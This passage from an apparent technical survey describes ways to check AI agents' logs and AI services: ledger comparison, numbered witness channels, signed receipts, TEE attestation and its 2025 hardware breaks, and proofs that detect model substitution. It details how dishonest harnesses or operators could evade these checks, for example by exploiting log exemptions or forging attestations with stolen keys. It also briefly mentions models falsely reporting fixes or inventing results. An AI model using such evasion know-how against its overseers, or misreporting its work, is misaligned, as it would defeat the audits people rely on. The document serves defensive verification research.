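The alternative is to give the checker a second record to compare with the first. Dai and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox that kept one, which they call the ledger. Any harness has to send requests to the model and act on the computer, so the ledger has two parts. One logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program that starts and every file that changes.

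A checker compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Suppose the ledger contains the model's replies A, B and C, while the record contains A, C and D. Looking up each ledger entry in the record shows that B is missing. Looking up each record entry in the ledger shows that D is not there, so the harness must have invented it or rewritten another reply. These checks correspond to the auditor's tests of completeness and occurrence, respectively.

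This method exposed all 28 false records that had passed aider's hash chain, and it was how the team discovered SWE-agent's dropped calls. The team also tried it on records with a single altered entry:

| Records | When the team wrote the rules | Alterations found | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, five harnesses | While working on these records, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
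| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | Partly after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | Before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | Before the runs | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last column counts false alarms about invented or rewritten text. The check for omissions also flagged some unaltered records, mostly because SWE-agent had left calls out of them.

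The figure of 1 in 115 depends on exemptions. A harness's record can legitimately contain text that never went to or from the model. For example, the harness saves the last tool output of a run but doesn't need to send it to the model. The rules exempt certain entries based on the record's structure, not the entries' wording. For the DeepSeek runs, the team wrote some exemptions after seeing the records. With only the exemptions they had specified beforehand, the method would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 originals.

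The GPT-5.5 runs are stronger evidence because the team fixed every rule and exemption in advance. The team also checked whether the rules were too lenient by comparing 199 honest records with the ledgers of different runs, and the method flagged all 199.

However, a dishonest harness can exploit the exemptions to avoid detection. One of the two alterations that the method missed in the first GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. This gap is serious because the final test result is often what a reader most wants to know. In an adversarial test, the method caught all 65 fabrications that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence. A one-line repair closed the second gap.

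### When the harness misleads the model too

A harness can also give the model false information. Dai and colleagues modified another harness, mini-swe-agent, to report failed tests as passes both to the model and in its own record. The false results then entered the ledger's log of model traffic, so the log matched the harness's record.

The other part of the ledger recorded exit codes, which exposed the lie. An exit code is a number that a program gives the operating system when it ends, showing whether it succeeded. The ledger took this number from the operating system, not from the harness. In 11 of the 14 runs, there was a failure for the harness to hide. The exit codes revealed all 11 and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. But an exit code reveals little else. If a program runs successfully and the harness changes the figures in its final output, the exit code stays the same.

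Whoever runs the sandbox owns the ledger and could rewrite it. The company that provides the model may keep its own copies of the requests and replies, which can be used to check the ledger. The team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the first GPT-5.5 test. They matched the ledger exactly and led to the same findings. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. A provider also cannot independently see what happens on the customer's computer, so its copies could not have exposed the false test results.

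Comparing two records can't show that a model's statements are true. If a model wrongly reports that it fixed a bug, an honest harness and the ledger will both contain the statement, so the records will match. The experiments were also limited to programming tasks of at most seven minutes, under one operator. In the first GPT-5.5 test, the harness could reach the internet only through the logging software. An agent on an ordinary laptop usually has many other routes, and the ledger would miss whatever went through them.

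### Numbered channels

Another approach makes omissions visible in the log itself. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for systems in which several agents work together. It places recorders, called witnesses, at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task handovers. Each witness numbers the entries on its channel. If entry 5 on the tool channel arrives straight after entry 3, software can immediately raise an alarm that entry 4 is missing.

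An operator who could sign entries would renumber them to close the gap. In HANSARD, each witness therefore keeps its signing key in a TEE and continuously publishes a summary of its log. If the missing entries are the latest ones, no gap appears in the numbering until another entry arrives. To address this, CORDE, the logging system described earlier, lets the user ask for the number of the latest entry.

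Numbering works only for events that a witness sees. If an agent sends data through a channel that no witness covers, no sequence will show a gap. Before the system starts, its operator must therefore sign and publish a list of which known channels witnesses cover and which they don't. An investigator can then tell whether evidence has gone missing or nobody arranged to collect it. The list can't include channels the operator doesn't know about, such as a hidden code in ordinary messages between agents.

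Collusion is harder to deal with, because a dishonest witness could ignore an event before giving it a number. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can prevent this within a single organisation. They want several organisations to keep separate logs, so that a false one is likely to conflict with the others. In their scheme, an investigator needs only one complete and unaltered log to describe what a witness recorded. To name the person or organisation responsible for harm, the investigator would also need evidence of what caused the harm and matching records from independent organisations.

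HANSARD is a design that its authors have not built, and they don't know whether recording at all five points would be practical in a busy system.

### Receipts from the service that received the action

When an agent books a flight or sends a payment, the airline or bank also knows what it received. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that such services issue signed receipts. In the March case, the recipients' mail servers could issue them.

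*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's runtime signs a receipt for each tool call. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't fabricate a receipt for a search that never happened. This helps catch models that make up results. But the operator controls the runtime and its key, so the receipts would not convince someone who distrusts the operator.

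Figuera's protocol, called Sello, instead gives each service its own key. It works as follows:

1. The agent presents a signed authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
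3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log.
4. The owner later searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

Neither the agent nor its operator can forge these receipts without a service's key. Each receipt is 467 bytes and adds about half a millisecond of computing time.

The main weakness is that an agent can avoid services that issue receipts. The owner would then see an empty log, as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera suggests that certain services could publish regular "heartbeat" receipts whether or not the agent contacts them, so that missing receipts would look suspicious. But the operator might block these too, and Figuera has not built this part. More fundamentally, no services used Sello when Figuera described it in May 2026, and they had little reason to start.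 Figuera thinks this might change if regulators required receipts, payment systems made them a condition of payment, or customers would pay more for services that issue them.

A service could also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt, or sign a second receipt for something that happened only once. If a real transaction would involve several services, the owner can look for matching receipts from the others, but if it would involve only one, there may be nothing to compare. Even without collusion, a service may have its own interest in a dispute. For example, an agency that sold an agent the wrong ticket could benefit from misstating what the agent ordered.

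The third problem is that someone may withhold genuine receipts. Suppose the log contains twenty receipts for an agent and the log's operator returns ten. Each has a valid proof that it is in the log, but nothing shows that ten others exist. The owner could download and search the whole log, or use several logs in the hope that at least one is run honestly. The operator could also sign a statement that the answer is complete, which would give the owner evidence if the statement turned out to be false. Sello's first version does not guarantee complete answers. Services can also publish receipts in the background after replying to the agent, so a crash before publication could presumably lose a receipt, as in Shaw's refund example.

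### The cost of a second record

The ledger in Dai and colleagues' GPT-5.5 test took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. It needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data, but two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Logging the model traffic added about a millisecond per call. This overhead is small for most uses, since a model often takes seconds to reply.

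Privacy is a bigger concern. A ledger of model traffic contains another copy of every document and message the agent sent to the model, and someone could steal or misuse it. Zhao advises that a second record keep only the fields needed to settle the claim. For the March emails, those would include the sender, recipient, time and attachment hash, but not the text. Such a record could not reveal changes to anything it left out. Dai and colleagues needed the full text because they were looking for any change, but a firm that decides in advance which claims it wants to support can collect much less.

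Sello encrypts its receipts, but its public log still shows which service signed each one and includes a hash of the agent's token. Anyone who has the token can find all the receipts linked to it, although only the owner can read them, and nobody can if the owner loses the decryption key. To limit how long private data remains, HANSARD would keep its published summaries for years but the underlying content for a shorter time.

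The second records that are easiest to obtain are often the least independent. A gateway run by a firm's IT department, for example, gives little assurance to a client who distrusts the whole firm. Outsiders are more independent but usually see only part of what happened. The model provider sees requests and replies, and each service sees only its own dealings with the agent. If the model provider also runs the agent, as when an AI company uses its own agents internally, its records are not independent, and an auditor has to look for others that are.

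## Valid signatures on false statements

Suppose a vendor sells an AI system that ranks job applicants. The vendor gives an employer a signed file of test scores, and its server runs the system in a TEE and produces an attestation. Every signature verifies, but these documents could still mislead the employer in at least five ways.

| Problem | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False input | The model scored 0.71 on a test, but an employee typed 0.79 into the file before the vendor signed it | Someone else repeats the test |
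| Uninspected software | The measurement matches the vendor's release, but no outsider has read the code, which marks down applicants with career gaps | A review of the source code, with a reproducible build |
| Incomplete measurement | The attestation covers the model but not its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), which tells it to prefer younger applicants | Measurements that include prompts, filters and tool settings |
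| Outdated measurement | The vendor loosens a filter after the server has started | A new measurement after each change |
| Misused key | Someone takes a signing key from a genuine processor and uses it to vouch for a server with no TEE | Usually nothing in the attestation itself |

### A wrong score in a signed file

*Position* includes an invented example of such a file, which it calls a risk manifest, for a system that screens résumés. One entry lists the model's AUC as 0.79. AUC measures how well a model ranks good candidates above poor ones, and guessing would score 0.5. A person or program has to enter the 0.79 before the vendor signs the file.

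The signature protects the file's integrity but does not make its contents true. For that, the score must be copied correctly and the test data must be representative and unmanipulated, so a vendor that reported a real score from hand-picked résumés would not meet this standard. *Position* calls for independent auditors to repeat the tests on the same data, identified by its hash. However, its own sample gives hashes for the model and two audit reports but identifies the test data only by name, region and size, so the vendor could give the auditor a different set of 50,000 résumés under the same name.

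The paper's claim that signing makes a falsehood provable and traceable to its signer is partly right. Suppose a vendor publishes a signed AUC of 0.79, and an auditor who obtains the model with the listed hash and the original test data gets 0.71. The signature and the hash prevent the vendor from claiming that it tested another model or never published 0.79. But the proof that the score is wrong comes from repeating the test, which an employer with only the signed file could not have done.

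Some statements are also too vague to prove false. The sample manifest gives a pass rate of 0.93 for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document such as a résumé. The manifest doesn't name the test, so the vendor could answer any worse result by saying its own test used different attacks. Even a clear contradiction doesn't show whether the vendor lied or made a mistake. The sample's signature comes from a company "compliance key", which doesn't identify the employee who entered the number. If the vendor can plausibly say that someone stole the key, even the company's responsibility is in doubt.

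Signing therefore deters false claims mainly when the claim is precise, the signer has kept its key safe, and someone is likely to repeat the test. *Position* proposes spot checks on the live system, which would make a repeat test more likely.

### What a matching measurement can miss

Large cloud companies run some software that outsiders can measure but not fully inspect. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes the firmware that starts protected virtual machines on Google's cloud. Google publishes the finished file and signs its measurements, so a customer can confirm that a machine started the file Google intended. But Google doesn't publish the source code, so customers would have to reverse-engineer the file to find out what it does. Microsoft has published the source code for a similar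 layer of its Azure cloud, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version comes from that code. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the software beneath an AI service on either cloud, even if the service's own developers work openly.

Measurements can also leave out parts that change how a system behaves. The sample manifest in *Position* has a hash for the model but no field for a system prompt. The vendor could add an instruction to prefer younger applicants, and the signed manifest would still match the model. The manifest also lists "model abuse monitoring" as a safeguard but gives none of its settings, so the vendor could weaken the monitoring without changing the manifest. Adding hashes of the prompt and settings would expose such changes without publishing the prompt or settings themselves, although someone would still have to read the prompt to judge whether it was fair.

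The Ritual developer found a similar omission in Google's attestation. When a virtual machine starts, the host computer passes it configuration tables, which can contain code. Google published no signed reference values for these tables, so a customer had nothing to compare them with. Publishing the firmware's source code would not fix this, because Google could still introduce harmful code through the tables.

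Other statements are true when signed and become false later. The sample manifest reports a test from 10 January 2026 and has an issue date of 15 January, but no expiry date. By autumn the employer might be hiring for different jobs and receiving different kinds of résumé, but the signature would still verify. *Position* suggests monitoring the live system and withdrawing its certificate if the results drift from the signed figures. This depends on honest monitoring, which the vendor would often do itself.

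Hardware can change after start-up too. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device used in the Battering RAM attack behaves normally at first and turns malicious later. A check made only at start-up would not detect the attack.

### The hardware attacks of autumn 2025

Battering RAM was one of three attacks that academics announced in September and October 2025. All three needed physical access to a server and got past the protection of its TEE.

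| Attack | Universities | Products affected | Server memory | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's GPU protection | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

The equipment for TEE.fail cost surprisingly little. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster*, a short account of the attack, that earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and think a hobbyist could do the same. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, TEE.fail reached the latest products because it works on DDR5, the newer memory standard. Those products include the protected virtual machines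 that AI services use.

TEE.fail's most serious result for attestation was that Chuang and colleagues stole a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. They could then sign any report they liked. According to the Ritual developer, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

Customers rely on the protected virtual machine to verify the Nvidia GPU, so a forged report about the processor also undermines the GPU's attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running two applications without any TEE protection, one of which was a chat interface for a language model. A user of such a service would have seen valid attestations even though the operator could read every prompt and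 swap the model.

The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Flashbots, which develops one of the blockchain systems attacked in the research, replied that the researchers had used a test machine and argued that this did not represent the security of its production system, which restricts who may operate the machines.

Physical access is not always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. The chip derives its signing keys from this secret.

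### How the chipmakers responded

Intel and AMD both replied that they do not promise that their products will stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, because it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the third attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigations.

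Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues point out that chipmakers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, while many customers adopt them so that they don't have to trust the operator, which partly explains the disagreement. Customers' confusion is somewhat understandable, because *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article on the three attacks, found more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false.

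The underlying weakness remains in current processors. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers used stronger memory protection but covered at most 512 megabytes. To cover a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a weaker form of encryption, and it told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change this in existing chips. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

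There are some partial defences. Intel's two newest affected generations of server processor have an optional mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects those generations too. Programmers can also make software harder to attack this way, though such measures are likely to be expensive, according to The Hacker News. Most redesign work since 2025 has instead aimed to show customers whose machine produced an attestation.

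### When the owner is the party being checked

Suppose the hiring vendor rents its server from a large cloud company. To tamper with that server, someone would have to get past guards and biometric locks, install a device and leave without a colleague reporting it. The cloud company has no stake in the vendor's claims about hiring, and it could lose its customers if a single whistleblower revealed the tampering.

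A vendor that owns the server has physical access to it, full control over it and as much time as it wants to attack it. The vendor also benefits if the false claim is believed. The same attack would be a serious crime in someone else's data centre, but here the vendor is modifying its own property, and only a few trusted employees need to know. This also applies to cloud companies that offer their own AI models, as Google and Amazon do, because for those models they are also the audited party.

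A vendor that claims to use a neutral cloud may be able to forge reports without touching the cloud's machines. It could buy one genuine processor, extract the key and sign false reports in its own office. Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a chip is. According to the Ritual developer, anyone can download Google's firmware and run it at home, and the resulting Intel attestation looks the same as one from Google's data centre. A cloud company's physical security therefore protects the employer only if the employer can tell that the report came from the company's data centre.

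### Linking an attestation to a known machine

Each server processor with a TEE has an identifier that appears in its attestation or in the chip maker's certificates. The machine's owner can sign a certificate that lists this identifier. In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, the employer checks the attestation as usual, then compares the chip's identifier with the one in the owner's certificate. A key from the vendor's office would fail this comparison, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

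TEE Anchor works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check on Intel machines. Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale. Apple's ledger of Google Cloud machines uses the same basic idea. AMD has long offered cloud companies a signing key that identifies the company, but other organisations can't readily get one.

Intel's own version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the format, and Intel has released free tools to create and check the endorsements. When the Ritual developer compared providers, Azure and Amazon already signed statements that identified their machines. Google did not for ordinary protected virtual machines, although it was reportedly working on something similar.

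All these methods establish who owns or manages a machine. The employer has to infer that the machine is in a safe place and that nobody has tampered with it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines. If the hiring vendor owns the server, the server's certificate amounts to the vendor vouching for itself.

Bronk and colleagues say that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Their format allows someone other than the owner to sign, so an independent inspector could sign it. But the endorsement would still contain only the owner's name, so the inspector would need another way to report the hardware's condition.

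### Guarding and inspecting the hardware

Proof of Cloud, an alliance of organisations that use TEEs, sends witnesses to the machines to confirm that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control. It plans to record the results in a shared public register. The Ritual developer reports that only this human check was in operation. Continuous monitoring was planned but not yet in use, and the public could not yet search the register. Checking processors one at a time would also be slow for an AI company with many thousands of them.

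An inspection shows only the state of a machine on the day of the visit. KU Leuven warns that someone with physical access, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace. The Ritual developer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. Occasional visits to a vendor's own data centre would therefore prove little unless someone independent also controlled access between visits. The vendor could arrange this by moving its servers to a building run by a neutral company, though that would cost money and be less convenient.

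Governments are harder to keep out. The United States can order a cloud company to hand over records and forbid it from telling the customer. The Ritual developer fears that similar orders could compel cloud companies and chip makers to help defeat a TEE, but acknowledges that part of this is speculation. Such orders would mostly threaten the secrecy of data. A government would have less reason to help a hiring vendor fake its test results, although it might for a company it considered strategically important.

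### Using several vendors

An employer could also ask for attestations from chips made by different companies. This would help against a flaw in one company's design, but it would have helped much less in 2025, because Intel and AMD encrypted memory in similar ways and TEE.fail worked on both. Nvidia's attestation added little protection because it depended on the processor beside it. Before counting two attestations as independent evidence, a checker needs to know whether one stolen key could defeat both.

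Spreading the work across different operators is more promising for some claims. If three unrelated companies run the same program on the same input, one honest company is enough to reveal that another has returned a different result. Honest machines running language models may also give different answers, so the comparison must allow for some variation. The Ritual developer points out that each extra operator is another place from which the model or the applicants' data could leak. An AI company that wants to protect its weights therefore has good reason to resist this arrangement.

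### Revoking keys

Once someone discovers that a key has been compromised, its issuer can add it to a public list of keys that verifiers should reject. Sakurai notes that chip makers can take time to do this after a report, so TEE Anchor lets the machine's owner withdraw its own certificate immediately. This is useful when an outsider has stolen the key, but little help when the owner is dishonest.

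Intel's format has no built-in way to revoke an individual endorsement, so issuers rely on expiry dates. Intel's tool sets a lifetime of five years by default. If the hiring vendor sold a server after one year, a valid endorsement could still name the vendor as the owner for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and a factory reset when a machine changes hands, because the reset creates a new identifier and makes the old endorsements useless. A reset doesn't repair the memory encryption, though, so anyone with physical access could attack the machine again.

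Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how Intel fixes part of a TEE by releasing new signed components, which operators install so that customers can rely on attestation again. But a customer who required the latest update would still have accepted the forged TEE.fail reports, because the stolen key came from a fully updated machine. Updates may not help with a stolen AMD root secret either, because someone who has it could presumably work out the chip's future keys. The only safe response would then be to stop accepting that chip.

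Revocation also requires someone to notice the theft. An owner who extracts a key from its own processor won't report it, and a careful one would forge only plausible reports. Suppose an investigator discovers in June that the hiring vendor had done this. The employer can reject new attestations from that chip, but it must also decide what to do about the ones it accepted in January. An outside timestamp could show that the vendor didn't backdate those reports, but not whether it already had the key when it signed them.

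## Checking that the declared model produced the output

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it and the people with access to that chip. Customers who don't want to rely on either can test the answers themselves or ask the provider for a mathematical proof that the declared model produced them. Both methods are meant to detect model substitution, where a provider advertises one model, or submits it for a safety test, and then serves another model or a cheaper compressed version.

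### Evidence of substitution

Substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It identified 17 widely used ones and ran a fingerprinting test on 24 endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests. Eleven of the 24 failed, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. Some shadow APIs scored nearly twice as high as the official model on harmfulness, so a safety test of the official model would have been of little use to their customers.

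A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because honest providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of tool use. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped its service from choosing the most likely words. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

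Some tests need only the text of the replies. *API-TAIL* calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the extreme cases. It sets its threshold using a range of legitimate configurations, because honest providers run the same model with different settings. Compression is harder to detect this way. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of services that ran the same model but stored its numbers with different precision. With eight queries, its test achieved an AUC between 0.67 and 1.00 on three models (random guessing would score 0.5). The services in each pair belonged to different companies, so differences other than precision may have helped the test tell them apart.

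### How a proof of inference works

Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey published in November, describes the main parts.

The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. It then writes the model's computation as a long list of equations between whole numbers. For each answer, it must prove that it knows weights and intermediate values that satisfy every equation, and that the weights match the commitment.

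Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. For example, the provider might claim that 2 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 13, where 2 and 5 are weights and 4 and 1 come from the prompt. The provider could reveal all the terms, but this would disclose the weights and leave the customer with as much work as the original computation. The sumcheck protocol instead lets the customer check the sum using a polynomial evaluated at a random point.

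1. The line a(x) = 2 + 3x gives the two weights at x = 0 and x = 1. The line b(x) = 4 − 3x gives the other two numbers.
2. The provider sends their product, g(x) = 8 + 6x − 9x². The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 5 = 13.
3. The customer picks a random number, say 10, and calculates g(10) = −832.
4. The provider uses its commitments to prove that a(10) = 32 and b(10) = −26. The customer multiplies these and gets −832, as expected.

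If the provider had claimed that the sum was 14, it would have had to send a different formula in step 2. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two values of x, so choosing x at random from a huge range would almost certainly expose the lie. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products needs 12 rounds. Real systems work with remainders after division by a prime, which keeps the numbers from growing. A zero-knowledge version also masks values such as a(10), because each one reveals something about the weights.

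Some steps in a model, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, are awkward to write as simple equations. For these, the two sides agree on a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries. The values for one common function, GELU, are off by 0.026 per cent on average.

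The provider usually derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, instead of waiting for the customer to choose them. Hashing makes the numbers impractical to manipulate. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later.

These checks work only if the software ties the proof to the committed weights. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of zkLLM, an early proof system for language models, and found that the proof still verified after they altered the weights. The code checked the calculation but not whether it used the committed values, so that version would not have protected a customer against a substituted model.

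### What proofs cost

zkLLM appeared in 2024 and could prove models with up to 13 billion parameters. The table compares it with later systems. The first five rows come from Xia and colleagues, and the last two from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The systems used prompts of different lengths and offer different levels of security, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Proof size | Hardware |
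|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | Under 200 kB | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.68 s | Not given | Server processor |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million) | 0.69–0.94 s | 13–18 MB | Server processor |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 s | Not given | Server processor |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 0.019 s | 4.4–7.9 MiB | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion) | 0.009 s | 18.8 MB | One H100 GPU |
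| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 s | 134.8 MiB | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on its largest model. Sable proves 4,096 tokens on a model more than twice that size in 92.5 seconds. Per parameter and token, it takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM, although its newer GPU accounts for part of the gain. At public GPU prices, the proof costs about 6.4 cents.

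Proving still takes far longer than running the model. For Sable, it takes 41 to 50 times as long. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, proving took 249 to 341 times as long as ordinary computation. They give four reasons for the gap:

- AI chips are fast because they use approximate numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers, up to about 256 bits in older systems, and one multiplication of that size requires many smaller ones.
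- The prover has to account for every intermediate value as well as the answer. For 16,384 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers and performs about 700 billion table lookups.
- The prover must encode and hash all the data it commits to, or put it through even slower calculations.
- The data may not fit in memory. DeepProve's use of main memory rose from 60 GB for a 64-token prompt to 260 GB for 1,024 tokens.

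Newer systems reduce the computation needed by using smaller numbers. Sable uses 31-bit numbers, which suit ordinary processors, but its designer had to prove that no calculation could exceed the limit and wrap round to a false answer. Sable also works through the model layer by layer, so it never holds the whole computation in memory.

Exact arithmetic also changes the model. Sable's proofs cover an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, which the provider has to serve in place of the original. The two versions rank the same next token as most likely only 86.3 per cent of the time. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests. The loss may be acceptable but, as with the compressed Llama model, an auditor should test the version that customers use.

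Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models that anyone can download. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a much larger model, but by default it proves only one token at a time. It can also check every token of a reply, but this option has three limitations that Sable doesn't have: it applies a looser standard, doesn't verify the random choices between possible tokens, and can't detect that a provider cut a reply short.

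### Cheaper checks

Several methods require less computation than a full proof but assume more about the provider or the checker. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are also fast, but they require trust in the hardware.

| Method | What the checker needs | Main assumption | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | The published commitment | The cryptography and software are sound | The committed model almost certainly produced this answer |
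| Spot check | The published commitment | A cheat runs another model and doesn't forge its internal values well | The provider probably didn't use a substantially different model |
| DiFR | The weights and the random seed | The checker knows how much honest machines vary | A batch of answers fits the declared model and settings |
| Repeated execution | Two or more providers with the weights | At least one is honest, and honest results match exactly | The agreed answer is correct |
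| Text-only test | Replies from a trusted copy of the model | The provider can't recognise test queries | The replies look like the declared model's |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) develops the spot check. The provider runs the model and commits to the value of every artificial neuron. The customer picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the provider reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights between them. The customer checks the arithmetic, picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the process until the path reaches the prompt. Checking isolated neurons works less well, because differences between models mostly appear in the later layers.

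On Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values, and the customer took 12.44 milliseconds to check the proof of about 3.4 MB. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove an answer and 2.36 seconds to check it, though its proof was only 183 kB.

The spot check distinguished Llama-2-7B's chat version from its base model, even though their weights are very similar. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge internal values that would pass as the chat model's, and none came close in about 3.5 million path tests. But a cheat could change just one neuron, and in a layer of 4,096 neurons a random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. They have not solved this problem for language models. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights.

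The most obvious check is to run the prompt again and compare the answers, but the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and gave 80 different answers.

DiFR allows for these small differences. Models normally choose each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a seed. If the checker has the same seed, it can reproduce the random numbers, and its choices should nearly always match the provider's. The checker feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model. For each possible token i, it calculates

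z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's preference for the token, g_i is the seeded random number and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are. The honest choice is the token with the highest z. If the provider chose another, the checker records how far it fell short. A token that scores 5.30 when the best scores 5.31 is probably the result of rounding, while a token that scores 2.10 probably isn't.

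In tests on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the declared model's outputs came from a mix of hardware, DiFR's standard score could not reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature on the largest model.

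DiFR requires the provider only to share the seed and sampling method. The checker can process all the tokens of an answer at once, which is faster than generating them. But the checker needs the model's weights, so ordinary customers can check only open models. If a provider won't share seeds, customers can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choices, but a dishonest provider could then serve the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for all the others.

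Karvonen and colleagues also offer a more sensitive version in which the provider sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values. This can detect 4-bit compression of the model from as few as two tokens. However, a provider could generate an answer with another model and then run the declared model on it to get valid fingerprints. This would save little money, but the provider could still use it to manipulate what customers read.

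Having several companies run the same computation can reveal a wrong answer, and a referee can then find out whose it is. Suppose two companies get different answers to the same prompt. Each has committed to its intermediate results, so the referee can compare them halfway through the computation. If they match there, the error came later; otherwise, it came earlier. Repeating this about 20 times locates the first disagreement among a million steps, and the referee recomputes only that step. Correct runs must produce exactly the same results, which in practice requires the same type of hardware and special software. The computation also has to be run at least twice, and the method fails if all the companies collude.

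### How many answers to check

Checking every answer is unnecessary if a provider substitutes models regularly. Let f be the share of answers that come from the wrong model, and k the number of answers checked at random. The chance that one checked answer is genuine is 1 − f, so the chance that all k are genuine is (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one substitution is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

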